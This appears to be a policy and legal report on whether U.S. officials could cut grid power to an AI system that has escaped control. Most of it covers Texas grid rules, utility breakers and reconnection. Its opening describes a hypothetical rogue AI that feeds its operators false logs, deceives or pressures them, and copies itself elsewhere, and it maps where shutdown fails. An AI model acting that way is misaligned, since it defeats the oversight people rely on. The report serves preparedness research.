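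In a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, four political scientists examined whether American officials could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, October 28, 2026). They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it swiftly within the law.

Colgan and colleagues place grid disconnection last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

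| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Cut network access and cancel credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
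| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5 | Force network providers to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data center landlords | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect it from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it moves to computers abroad |

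Officials would need the sixth rung only if the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree in time that control has been lost. They point out that a capable system could cause any of these by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. That shared cause would make all four more likely to happen together than if they were independent.

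Colgan and colleagues use an emergency of moderate size as their main example, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a much larger one. A firm licenses a commercial model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer that licensed the model has no control over the adapted version or the machines running it.

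They then describe five ways a shutdown order could fail. These include difficulty finding where the system is physically running, on-site power that keeps data centers running after they lose the grid (as happened in two recent events), and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They argue that existing policy proposals do not solve these problems because they focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

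The rules described above support the legal part of the finding. NERC's standards, retail tariffs and section 202(c) all allow disconnection for electrical reasons, but none of them clearly covers a customer that is dangerous when its connection is electrically safe. Colgan and colleagues call the grid "at best a weak backstop" and expect that a shutdown over a company's objection would have to go through the courts.

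Finding the system is less of a problem at a gigawatt campus such as Stargate Abilene, whose location is widely known. The paper is about the sites where AI models run for their users, which need far less computing than training does and can therefore be small, numerous and hard to find. A system that started at a campus could still have copies elsewhere, and Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up on new machines faster than officials can act.

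*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an earlier report for RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), covers the same kind of emergency more broadly. Colgan and colleagues use its definition of loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The report recommends, among other things, that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. Those measures would mainly help on the lower rungs of the ladder, by making an escape less likely or easier to notice, while the Brown paper deals with the problem after they have failed.

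Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, also found very little work on what to do once a system is operating outside human control. His framework covers containing the system, neutralizing the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand. For a campus, that preparation could include written authority for a named person to open the breakers and a rehearsed list of which breakers to open.

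### If the companies cooperate

The Brown paper's finding applies when private firms do not act voluntarily. If they do act voluntarily, the law is much less of an obstacle. A customer may stop taking power at any time, subject to its contracts, though its staff would be wise to warn the utility before opening the main breakers.

However, an operator willing to disconnect its campus could usually shut down the servers instead, which is the fourth rung. Opening the breakers would help if the operator no longer trusted its own control systems, for example if intruding software had taken over the tools that manage the servers and the building's power. The operator could then phone the utility and ask it to open the grid-side breakers, which run on a separate control system. The operator's consent would remove most of the utility's legal risk, and the main remaining problem would be the batteries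 and generators on the site.

Disconnecting a leased campus might require more than one company's consent. At Stargate Abilene, for example, any company in the chain between OpenAI and Lancium could hesitate because of its obligations to the others. A landlord cutting off an unwilling tenant would need grounds in the lease, or risk a claim for the lost computing.

The hardest case for a utility is when officials ask for a disconnection and the customer objects. The control-room operator could still open the breakers, since the equipment does not check for legal authority. The utility's lawyers would have to decide whether to disconnect the campus and defend the decision later, or wait for a judge. Courts can issue temporary orders quickly in urgent cases, sometimes before hearing from the other side, but the government would still need a legal basis for its claim and evidence that this campus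 was the right one to shut down.

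## The Texas rules on disconnecting large loads

Texas's rules for disconnecting large electricity customers all exist to protect the grid. Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), enacted in June 2025 and often called the "kill switch" law in the press, requires utilities to prepare to curtail new high-voltage customers when electricity runs short. ERCOT's planning rules require a breaker that can be opened remotely. Since August 2026, ERCOT has also had the power to order some data centers off the grid after they fail to cope with a disturbance, but none of these rules gives it a switch to disconnect customers itself.

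### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The part of SB 6 closest to a kill switch is section 39.170(a) of the Texas Utilities Code, which took effect on June 20, 2025. *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025) directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas to require ERCOT to ensure that utilities have a protocol for curtailing customers connected at transmission voltage. The protocol applies during firm load shed, when a grid operator orders compulsory cuts because supply cannot meet demand. It must include installing "any necessary equipment or technology" before the customer connects. The utility must also confer with the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate how they shed load.

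Under this provision, the utility curtails the load. It could do so with a breaker or by signaling the campus's own control system to reduce consumption, which would leave the connection closed and might let part of the campus keep running. The provision does not require a remotely operated breaker or let ERCOT operate any equipment, so press accounts that describe a switch controlled by ERCOT overstate the law.

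An earlier version of the bill was slightly stricter. It would have made each utility install the necessary equipment or require someone else to install it. The enacted wording makes installation part of the protocol and adds "or technology," which gives utilities more room to rely on software.

Section 39.170(a) covers customers based on their voltage, with no minimum size, and applies to loads connected after December 31, 2025. The earlier version exempted critical gas facilities and "critical load" industrial customers, which are broadly sites where losing power would endanger people on the premises. A data center would not normally qualify for either exemption.

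The law may not cover Stargate Abilene. The campus's 345 kV substation first went live on December 19, 2025, 12 days before the cutoff, although some of its transformers went live in 2026. If the commission treated the load added later as newly connected, the law would cover that part of the campus. Microsoft's expansion next door is due to open in 2027, so the law would cover it if it connected at transmission voltage.

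### What happens before firm load shed

SB 6 also provides for milder steps before compulsory cuts, including a voluntary service in which ERCOT pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce demand. According to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), ERCOT buys these reductions through competitive procurement and calls on them with 24 hours' notice when it anticipates an emergency.

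Under the earlier version of the Texas Legislature's bill, once ERCOT has used all its available market services except those that stabilize frequency, it can also direct a utility to make a large customer either run its backup generators or curtail its load. The bill defines backup generators as those that cannot export to the grid and can together serve at least half the site's demand, which is 500 MW at a gigawatt campus. A campus with enough generators could obey the order without shutting down any servers.

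SB 6 has separate rules for new large loads that share a connection with an existing power plant. The Public Utility Commission of Texas may attach conditions to these arrangements, including curtailment during certain events. According to the commission, ERCOT said it would recommend curtailing these loads before other firm loads.

### The dispute over remote breakers

The requirement for a remotely controlled breaker comes from ERCOT's planning rules. ERCOT proposed it in *PGRR115* (2024), a revision to those rules dated May 28, 2024, before SB 6 became law. ERCOT described the requirement as formalizing existing practice. It had applied a similar requirement to large loads since March 2022 and to generators since June 2018.

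In July 2024 a group of steel makers, filing as ERCOT Steel Mills, objected that opening a breaker remotely without telling the plant would be "extremely dangerous" and could threaten lives. A steel mill may have molten metal in its furnaces or hanging from cranes when the power stops. The mills proposed that the transmission operator keep control of the disconnecting device but operate it manually, after notifying the customer and following generally accepted safety standards.

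ERCOT replied in August that manual equipment would slow the response to a threat, when it wanted a faster one. It also considered a new notice requirement unnecessary because existing rules already required utilities to give as much notice of an interruption as practicable. Under those rules, a utility could also disregard an instruction that would create an undue threat to safety, undue risk of injury or undue damage to equipment.

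Much of the danger the mills described comes from the lack of warning. Opening the breaker by hand without calling the mill would put its staff at the same risk, and an operator with remote control can still phone first. But the safety exception ERCOT pointed to is weaker than it looks, because a utility's control room may not know what is happening inside the plant when the instruction arrives. The notice rule also has a gap, because notice may not be practicable in a fast emergency.

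The objection is weaker at a data center. Batteries normally keep the servers running when grid power stops, and a sudden disconnection is more likely to damage equipment or interrupt computing than to injure anyone. Staff working on the electrical system could still be at risk, so utilities coordinate planned switching with them.

The mills repeated their objection in September and December 2024, but ERCOT kept the remote-control requirement. At the committee vote in March 2025, CMC Steel abstained along with a chemical company and a power generator, and ERCOT recorded no votes against. The commission approved the revision on May 15, 2025, five weeks before SB 6 took effect. The revision came into force on December 15, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025).

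The adopted text, in section 9.2.5 of ERCOT's *Planning Guide* (2025), requires loads of 75 MW or more connected at transmission voltage to have the isolating breakers described earlier. If a load has no generator alongside it, the breakers must be "under the remote control" of the transmission operator. The text does not specify who owns the breakers, so a utility could meet the requirement with its own or by controlling the customer's.

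When a campus shares its connection with a generator, its isolating breakers must instead be remotely controllable at the direction of a qualified scheduling entity, a company that schedules power and communicates with ERCOT on behalf of others, such as the owner of a power plant. ERCOT would therefore send its instruction to that company, and the utility might have no remote control over the breaker between the plant and the campus. The same revision requires the utility to have remote control of the breakers where the plant meets the grid, but opening those would also cut off the plant.

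### The 1,000 MW limit and the number of breakers

The same part of the Planning Guide contains the 1,000 MW limit described earlier. ERCOT first proposed it as a cap on the load at one connection point and based the figure on studies of Southern Cross, a planned direct-current link to the neighboring grid. The adopted text instead limits how much load one event may cut off. It applies to projects whose first connection study was submitted on or after June 1, 2025. An older project is also covered if it later adds 75 MW or more, or moves its connection to a different circuit.

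The limit does not cover a fault on a busbar or inside a breaker, which NERC classifies separately. It therefore does not by itself require a developer to build two switching stations. A large campus could bring several circuits into one yard, as long as no event the limit covers would disconnect more than 1,000 MW.

If each supply serves its own part of a campus, the smallest number of separate supplies is the campus's load divided by 1,000 MW, rounded up. A 1 GW campus needs one, a 1.2 GW campus two and a 4 GW campus four. If each supply has one isolating breaker, an operator would have to open at least that many breakers to disconnect the campus.

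Real campuses will usually have more, because developers want smaller circuits for their own reliability. With 250 MW circuits, as in the six-breaker ring, and one isolating breaker per circuit outside the ring, a 1 GW campus would have four breakers to open and a 4 GW campus would have sixteen. At the 15 seconds per breaker assumed earlier, a control room would need about one minute to disconnect the smaller campus and four minutes to disconnect the larger one.

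### The connection rule of September 2026

SB 6 also required the commission to write standards for connecting large loads, which it adopted as 16 TAC 25.194 in September 2026. The law did not require those standards to include disconnection equipment. In the Texas Legislature's earlier version of the bill, the list of required standards covers study fees of at least $100,000, proof that the customer controls the site, financial commitments and disclosure of backup generators, but not breakers.

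According to GT's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a March draft of the rule applied to new connections of 75 MW or more, sites expanding to that size for the first time, and existing large sites adding at least 75 MW more. The Planning Guide already requires new campuses at transmission voltage to have a remotely controlled breaker, regardless of the connection rule.

### Ordering a data center off the grid

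The strongest power to disconnect data centers in Texas comes from the ride-through rules, which are meant to keep them connected. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) describes ride-through as a facility's ability to stay on the grid during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. Many data centers switch to backup power within milliseconds of a disturbance. If several do so at once, the resulting rise in frequency can trip power plants and cause wider outages.

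ERCOT puts the danger point at 3,200 MW of computational load liable to trip in one area when voltage falls. Three one-gigawatt campuses would come close to that. In its April filing, *NOGRR Comments* (2026), ERCOT counted requests to connect more than 375,000 MW of computational load by 2030, over four times its system's current peak demand. It did not expect all of that load to be built.

The commission approved the ride-through rules on July 9, 2026, and they took effect on August 1. They apply to large computational loads, meaning data centers and cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out how long such a load must stay connected at each voltage:

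| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | May disconnect |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Continuous |
| 80% to below 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to below 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

When voltage falls below 80 percent, the campus may draw less power from the grid to get through the disturbance. Once voltage recovers to above 90 percent, the campus must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier consumption within two seconds. It must stay connected continuously while the grid's frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and for 299 seconds in bands on either side of that range.

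The longest of the six faults in NERC's July 2024 case lasted 66 milliseconds, less than half the shortest time in the table. The Texas standard would have required a campus to stay connected through any one of them. A fault that continues because a breaker has failed can last 150 to 250 milliseconds, so a campus near it might still be allowed to disconnect.

A campus that fails to ride through a grid disturbance normally gets time to fix the problem. Under the frequency rules, the customer has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find and report the cause, another 90 to submit a plan, and 180 more to carry it out, for a total of 360 days unless ERCOT allows longer.

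If ERCOT finds that continued operation after the failure poses "an imminent risk to local or system reliability," it may, without waiting, require the load to disconnect and stay off until the customer demonstrates to ERCOT's satisfaction that it can comply. E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* reported in June that a data center unable to withstand disruptions could be ordered off until it complied. That summary omits the required finding of imminent risk, so it makes ERCOT's power sound broader than it is.

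A campus that disconnects too easily during a fault can be ordered off the grid because ERCOT is concerned about the sudden loss of load. If the campus disconnects at a planned time, the grid operator can adjust generation first, and the campus cannot trip in the next disturbance while it is off.

The order goes to the customer. If the customer refused, ERCOT could instruct the transmission operator to open the breakers required by the Planning Guide. An older campus might not have such breakers, but it might also be exempt from the ride-through rules. Those rules exempt loads that were operating or had ERCOT's written approval to energize by November 14, 2025, and some projects that had reached late stages of development by then. A campus loses its exemption if it later adds 75 MW or more.

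ERCOT also planned a less drastic measure for data centers that wanted to connect before the rules were final. It tested a computer model of each data center against voltage disturbances. If the model failed in a way that would push the grid past an operating limit, ERCOT would let the data center connect but make it subject to curtailment, once ERCOT had the necessary control-room tools and procedures.

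### Whether ERCOT may regulate its customers

The ride-through rules set off a legal dispute over whether ERCOT can impose requirements on customers. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers (TIEC), which represents large industrial users, argued that state law gives ERCOT no such power. The law lists the companies that must follow ERCOT's rules, including utilities, retailers and power generators, and customers are not on the list. TIEC wanted to replace the word "requirements" with "guidance" and leave binding terms to the utilities. It also argued that ERCOT lacked the technical expertise to regulate large loads, and that the same authority could extend to home air conditioners.

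ERCOT replied that its statutory duty to ensure the grid's reliability is not restricted to particular companies, equipment or risks. It argued that the list names who must follow its rules but does not exempt everyone else. It cited qualified scheduling entities, which are not on the list and have followed its rules since the market began. It called the air-conditioner argument a straw man because home units do not threaten the grid's stability in the same way.

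The scheduling entities are a weaker example than ERCOT suggests, because those companies choose to do business in its market. A data center that buys power from a retailer may have no such relationship with ERCOT. The connection process for large loads is a better example, because it already requires customers to pay fees, supply information and limit their consumption, whether or not they are registered with ERCOT. TIEC could answer that ERCOT may also have lacked the authority for some of those requirements, and that nobody had yet challenged them in court.

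The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for data center companies, focused on timing and engineering in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026). It opposed rapid adoption and asked for a process for engineers from both sides to work out a solution. It also sought different voltage and frequency thresholds, and a later cutoff that would exempt more projects. However, according to Webb's *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (2026), data centers and other large users also challenged ERCOT's authority, arguing that neither ERCOT nor the commission could regulate retail customers of any size.

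The head of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies, told Webb that complying would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. At that rate, the cost for a gigawatt campus would be $500 million to $1 billion. But the estimate comes from an opponent of the rules, and designing a new data center for ride-through may cost less than rebuilding an existing site.

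The commission's staff answered the objection to the commission's authority in a memo by R. Floyd Walker. He distinguished between regulating a data center's infrastructure and regulating the data center itself. Rules for home wiring affect homeowners, he wrote, but nobody could reasonably describe them as regulating homeowners. The commissioners approved the rules 5-0.

Walker's comparison works best for the technical settings that determine when equipment disconnects. It works less well for the rules as a whole, because they place the duty on "a Customer" and let ERCOT order that customer's load off the grid. A court might still uphold them by reasoning that ERCOT's reliability duty has to cover the equipment that threatens reliability.

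The courts may have to settle the question, but TIEC is not the most likely party to sue now. Its lawyer told Webb that the rules do not affect its members, although it would plan to sue over future requirements that did. Texas RE, which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in the ERCOT region, reports in *Large Load Risk* that a draft NERC white paper recommends the Texas rules as a baseline for NERC's own requirements. Other states may therefore face the same argument.

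### Which uses the Texas powers cover

| Power | Loads covered | What triggers it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid demand reduction | Customers of at least 75 MW that sell the service | An expected emergency, with 24 hours' notice | The customer, when ERCOT calls on it |
| Backup power or curtailment | Customers covered by the new connection standards, generally 75 MW or more | A shortage that remains after ERCOT has used its market services | The customer, on the utility's instruction |
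| Curtailment during firm load shed | Transmission-voltage loads connected after December 31, 2025, with exemptions | An order for firm load shed | The utility, in coordination with the customer where feasible |
| Disconnection under the ride-through rules | Computational loads that are not exempt | A ride-through failure followed by a finding of imminent risk to reliability | The customer, on ERCOT's order |

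These uses do not include stopping an AI system. If a campus running a dangerous system rode through every disturbance and the grid had power to spare, none of the triggers would apply. The rules also would not apply to GW Ranch or Project Kilby while those campuses had no grid connection.

As with the federal powers, the outcome could be different if the AI system endangered the grid itself. In 2019, when no specific rule applied, ERCOT relied on its general reliability duty to stop new connections of small generators until it had suitable requirements for them. It could make the same argument for disconnecting a campus, but it would need evidence of a threat to the grid, and TIEC disputes such a broad reading of ERCOT's powers.

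## Whether the site operator can refuse, delay or undo a disconnection

A campus operator cannot stop the utility from opening the utility's own breakers, and cannot close them again. If the order is to open the campus's own main breakers, the operator's staff may have to carry it out, so they can delay it. The utility can usually then cut the supply further upstream, though this may affect other customers. An operator that wants more time has a better chance of getting it in court, if it has enough notice to go there before the disconnection.

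### When the utility opens its own breakers

A utility can open a grid-side breaker in its switching station without any action by the campus. It owns the trip coil, the battery that powers the coil and the link to the control room. Control room staff may phone the site first, but the breaker opens whether or not anyone answers.

Utilities' published rules bar customers from operating these controls. CenterPoint Energy's *Specification for Customer-Owned Substation Design* (2026), which applies in the Houston area, gives the utility sole control over the breakers it owns and operates at sites with 75 MW or more of generation, or of generation and load combined. In California, PG&E's *Transmission Interconnection Handbook* (2023) assigns the utility all physical switching of its own equipment, including restoring it, under the grid operator's instructions.

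A campus with its own power plant may be an exception. CenterPoint Energy's *Amendment One to ERCOT Standard Generation Interconnection Agreement* (2025), a contract with a power plant owner, includes the utility's switching procedures, last revised in 2020. Under those procedures, if a plant has no breaker of its own for connecting a generator, the plant's owner controls the utility breakers used to connect it. The utility keeps control of the disconnect switches beside them. The 2026 specification may allow this arrangement, since it covers breakers that the utility both owns and operates.

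### When the order is for the customer's breakers

If the utility cannot operate a customer-side main breaker remotely, its control room has to phone the site. Someone there must answer, have authority to act and agree to do it. PG&E requires a customer to have an operator its control center can reach at any hour, and that operator must follow the center's instructions in a system emergency. CenterPoint Energy likewise requires customers to switch substation equipment in an emergency as ERCOT or the utility's control room directs. Its procedures apply to any customer that owns high-voltage equipment connected to its system, not just power plants.

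Staff might still delay because they want to reach a manager first or because a tenant is objecting on another line. Refusing would breach the agreement, but the breaker would stay closed while the companies argued.

If the site operator refused, the utility would open its own breakers instead. In some yards, such as the six-breaker ring, that would also break the path between the grid lines. A refusal would delay the utility and perhaps weaken the grid for a while, but the campus would still lose its supply.

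The Texas planning rules require remote control of disconnection for new large loads with no generator alongside them, so site staff don't have to act. Staff would be needed again if the communication link failed. CenterPoint Energy requires customers to tell its control room immediately if any communications equipment fails.

### Yards the customer owns and the utility controls

Upstream switching is less attractive when the customer owns the substation where the grid lines meet. TNMP's definitions would make it hard for a developer to keep ownership of a ring that joins two grid lines. CenterPoint Energy does nearly the opposite at 138 kV. A customer with a load of at least 75 MW must build its own breaker-and-a-half substation or a ring with no more than six breakers, and CenterPoint attaches its lines to structures inside the substation. CenterPoint describes such a substation as an integral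 part of its transmission network.

If a customer like this refused to open its breakers, the nearest utility-owned breakers could be at the far ends of the lines. The specification avoids this problem by giving the utility control of every breaker and disconnect device needed to keep the grid connected or follow ERCOT's instructions, even though the customer buys and owns the breakers and relays. The utility also calculates and applies the settings on the relays that protect its lines. The breakers must be "trip-free", meaning that a command to close cannot keep a breaker closed when it receives a signal to open.

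These terms cover 138 kV substations. A gigawatt campus would more likely connect at 345 kV, for which the utility added a specification in 2024.

### Access rights and locks

A utility's crew may need to enter a customer's yard if remote control fails, or to lock a switch open. CenterPoint Energy requires access to customer-owned substations at all times. Its switching procedures allow an authorized representative to enter the customer's premises to carry out switching orders. They also warn that a customer who delays switching after an outage can harm neighboring customers who may be waiting for power from the same lines.

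In another filing with the Texas commission, CenterPoint Energy agrees to supply locks for switchyard gates, control-building doors and disconnect switches, chained in series with the customer's locks. Opening either lock opens the gate, so a CenterPoint crew doesn't have to wait for the customer's key. PG&E requires each customer to have a disconnect or similar switch that PG&E staff can reach and that can be locked open.

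A guard can keep a utility crew out even if the utility has a right of access. The utility could ask a court to enforce that right, but in an emergency it would be quicker to open breakers somewhere else.

### Notice and disputes

How long an operator can delay a disconnection by legal means depends on the reason for it. The table gives terms from the utilities' published documents.

| Reason | Notice or procedure | What the customer can do |
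|---|---|---|
| Emergency on the grid | CenterPoint Energy may interrupt service; its procedures set no notice period for this | Complain or sue afterward |
| Maintenance, construction or repairs | TNMP gives five business days' notice | Negotiate the timing; the utility tries to use the customer's own outages or another acceptable time |
| Flicker or distorted current from the customer's equipment | TNMP may disconnect after the customer's own remedies fail and it has notified the customer | Dispute the cause, or fix the problem |

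A customer has the most room to argue under the power-quality procedure, because it begins only if "the parties determine" that the customer's facility is causing the problem. The customer could delay that finding by blaming another source. If the finding goes against the customer, TNMP may keep the facility disconnected until the problem is resolved, which could take a long time.

In a dispute over unpaid bills or breach of contract, the customer can use the notice period and complaint process described earlier. The contract may also have a dispute clause that sends the disagreement to senior managers, then to a mediator or arbitrator. The clause's wording determines whether the utility has to keep supplying the campus in the meantime. Even a clause that requires continued supply might make an exception for emergencies.

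The customer can also ask a court for an injunction forbidding the disconnection or requiring the utility to restore service. A U.S. court generally considers whether the customer is likely to win its case, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, how an injunction would affect the utility, and the public interest. Lost computing is easy to price, which weakens a claim of irreparable harm unless the customer can show that the outage would destroy its business.

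A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours or days, so five business days' notice of a disconnection would give a campus's lawyers time to ask for one. In an emergency, a control room with instructions ready could disconnect the campus in a few minutes, and the lawyers would then be asking the court to order reconnection. In federal court, a restraining order issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period.

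### The Rhodium case

A limited search found no case in which a customer of this size went to court to stop a utility from disconnecting it. The closest example is a dispute in Rockdale, Texas, between the bitcoin miner Rhodium and Whinstone, its landlord and power supplier. Whinstone is owned by Riot Platforms, a competitor of Rhodium.

Whinstone sued several Rhodium companies on May 2, 2023, claiming unpaid hosting fees and asking the court to confirm that it could end their agreements. On November 27, its private security guards entered Rhodium's 125 MW site and removed the employees, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Texas Bitcoin Mining Operation Shut Down By Host's Armed Security* (2023). Rhodium Enterprises announced that Whinstone had also cut off the power. Rhodium Enterprises obtained a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which protects a party while a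 case continues.

Rhodium later entered bankruptcy. In an opinion dated December 16, 2024, the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas (2024) addressed which agreements applied and whether any breach had ended them. Rhodium called the outcome a "major legal victory" in its announcement. Later that month, The Energy Mag's *Rhodium Sold Temple Bitcoin Mine for $40M; co-CEO Departs* (2024) reported that the miners were back on in Rockdale.

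The landlord, Whinstone, still ended up with nearly all of Rhodium's assets. On December 17, 2025, the court approved a plan to wind Rhodium down that included a $185 million deal for them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Approved to Wind Down Operations* (2025).

Another miner won a similar order in Delaware. Law360's *Host Co. Can't Force Bitcoin Miner From Pa. Property, For Now* (2025) reported that a judge temporarily barred a hosting company in Pennsylvania from using more than 20,000 mining systems or blocking access to them. The dispute was over access to the machines and reportedly involved a $17,000 interest fee.

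These cases are most relevant to an AI company that rents its campus, because a landlord might control the breakers. They are less useful for a dispute with a utility, which could rely on a tariff approved by regulators or an instruction from the grid operator. Miners who challenged a public utility in Washington State did worse. A federal court refused to block a new electricity rate for them, finding it neither discriminatory nor arbitrary, according to The Block's *Miners shocked by electricity price surge in Washington State* (2019). That case was about price, but a court might similarly ask whether a utility's decision to disconnect a customer was discriminatory or arbitrary.

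### Who can close the breakers again

A site operator cannot restore grid power by closing the customer-side main breaker while the grid-side breakers are open, because the circuit between them is dead. If the campus is running its own generators, closing the breaker could also energize that circuit and endanger a crew working there. CenterPoint Energy sets the relays that prevent a customer's generators from feeding power back into CenterPoint's system.

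The utility's control room decides when to close the grid-side breakers. It may need someone else's agreement first, depending on why they opened:

| Why the breakers opened | Who must act or agree before power returns |
|---|---|
| A relay tripped for a brief fault on a line | Nobody, if automatic reclosing succeeds; otherwise the control room |
| A lockout relay operated after a fault in equipment | Whoever inspects the equipment and resets the relay, then the control room |
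| Planned work | The person in charge of each crew, then the control room |
| Firm load shed | The grid operator, then the utility's control room |
| ERCOT's order after a ride-through failure | ERCOT, once the customer has demonstrated that it can comply |
| A court order | The court that made it, or a higher one |

CenterPoint Energy's automatic reclosing controls typically make their first attempt about one second after a line trips and finish the sequence within about a minute. Utilities normally design these controls so that an operator's command to open a breaker does not start them.

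The rules for reconnecting are less uniform when only the customer's breakers are open. CenterPoint Energy requires customers whose substations connect directly to its lines to get instructions from its control room before returning equipment to service. PG&E's rules depend on the type of service and whether the site is staffed. Customers on interruptible service may not reconnect after an emergency until PG&E's control center authorizes them. An unstaffed site needs permission after a manual separation, or after its automatic restoration equipment has locked out. The operator of a staffed site must notify the control center before connecting, and must follow its instructions during an emergency. A staffed campus on ordinary service might therefore need only to give notice outside emergencies.

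A customer that controls its own breaker could physically close it against instructions. If the utility expects that, it can open the grid-side breakers too, or have a crew lock a disconnect switch open.

### What lockout relays, tags and synchronism checks prevent

A lockout relay opens the breakers around faulty equipment and keeps them from closing until someone resets it, usually by hand. Without it, an operator who didn't know that a transformer had failed internally might re-energize it and start a fire. When a substation uses lockout relays for tripping, CenterPoint Energy requires two independent ones for each zone, so that the zone is still protected if one fails.

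Hold tags protect people working on equipment, and under CenterPoint Energy's switching procedures nobody may operate a device with a hold tag on it "under any circumstances". If the person in charge of a crew can't release the equipment, their supervisor may do so after informing every member of the crew. The campus cannot release the equipment on behalf of the utility's workers.

A synchronism check matters when both sides of an open breaker are live, as they would be if the campus were running on its own turbines. Each side's voltage rises and falls about 60 times a second, and the two may be out of step. If their voltages are equal in size, the voltage across the open breaker is

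V(gap) = 2 × V × sin(δ / 2)

where V is the normal voltage and δ is the angle between the two sides. At 10 degrees the gap voltage is about 17 percent of normal. At 60 degrees it equals the normal voltage, and at 180 degrees it is twice that. Closing the breaker at a large angle would cause a surge of current and could damage a generator's shaft.

The angle keeps changing unless both sides run at exactly the same frequency. If the campus runs at 60.1 Hz and the grid at 60 Hz, the angle changes by 36 degrees a second, and the two sides line up every 10 seconds. The check blocks the close command unless the voltages and frequencies match closely enough and the angle is small enough. In a ring or breaker-and-a-half yard, CenterPoint Energy also requires a panel with a dial, a voltmeter and three lights, placed where staff can see it from the breaker controls.

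Passing the check does not give anyone permission to close the breaker. For smaller sites, with less than 75 MW of generation and load combined, CenterPoint Energy bars customers from reconnecting an islanded system without its control room's approval and coordination. TNMP makes generator owners responsible for synchronizing and coordinates it with its control room and ERCOT.

### A second utility connection

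A campus with two utility connections may recover part of its supply even if the breakers opened to disconnect it stay open. When one connection goes dead, automatic switchgear can move the load to the other within seconds, without anyone at the site defying an order. To disconnect the whole campus, the utility therefore has to open both connections or tell the customer not to transfer the load.

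The second connection also needs enough capacity. At Stargate Abilene, the 138 kV substation provides only a sixth of the campus's total substation capacity. Even if that substation's circuits could feed every building, most of the load would have to stay off or run on the gas plant.

If both connections belong to one utility, its operators can normally monitor and open both from the same control room. If they belong to different utilities, the two would have to coordinate, perhaps through the grid operator, and an instruction to only one of them would leave the other's connection live.

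Utilities regulate these transfers because joining two supplies through a customer's switchgear could send grid power through equipment not built to carry it. We Energies' *Customer Substation Manual* (2019) covers automatic transfer for two lines that serve either a common load or separate loads. It also covers interlocks, which prevent a device from operating unless others are in the right position. CenterPoint Energy does not allow key-based interlocks on customer-owned 138 kV equipment.

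### How service returns

After an unplanned outage, the utility first has to find out why the breakers opened. If high-voltage breakers stay open in a customer's directly connected substation, CenterPoint Energy sends a crew to record which relays operated and reset their indicators. In an emergency, a qualified person authorized by the customer may switch the equipment before the crew arrives, but only on instructions from the control room.

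After maintenance, the crew removes its grounding cables and calls the control room to report how many people are clear of the equipment, how many grounds it has removed and whether any device has more than one hold tag. The controller then authorizes the crew to carry out the original switching steps in reverse. The crew moves everyone to a safe distance, removes the tags as it goes and calls again when it has finished.

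A utility can also refuse to restore power to a substation that is no longer fit for service. CenterPoint Energy reserves the right to refuse to energize any customer-owned substation that doesn't meet the company's specification. A customer that altered its equipment while disconnected might need another review before reconnecting.

Once the high-voltage circuits are live, staff energize the campus's transformers, usually one at a time. A transformer can briefly draw several times its normal current when switched on, even with nothing connected to it. Cooling and other building systems normally come back before the servers. Staff then add the computing load in stages so the grid operator can increase generation to match and the voltage stays within limits.

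There seems to be no published time for restoring a whole gigawatt campus. TNMP promises to restore service after maintenance "as quickly as possible" but gives no number of hours. As a rough comparison, the Tomago smelter's potline was back in six minutes. At that rate, restoring four 250 MW campus circuits one after another would take 24 minutes, assuming no damage, no outstanding tags and enough generation on the grid. Restarting the computing jobs could take longer.

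## What keeps running after the grid connection opens

How long a campus keeps computing after its grid breakers open depends on its on-site power sources. GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) stop within a fraction of a second without backup power. A campus with enough batteries and diesel generators can run at full capacity for a day or more, and one with its own gas plant may not stop at all. Large groups of Virginia data centers have switched to backup power three times since 2024, which is good evidence that backup works at gigawatt scale.

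### The first minutes

When the last grid breaker opens, voltage on the campus side collapses unless a generator is already running there. A server's power supply typically stores enough energy to run the server for 10 to 20 milliseconds, so the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has to take over within about one cycle of the alternating current, or 17 milliseconds.

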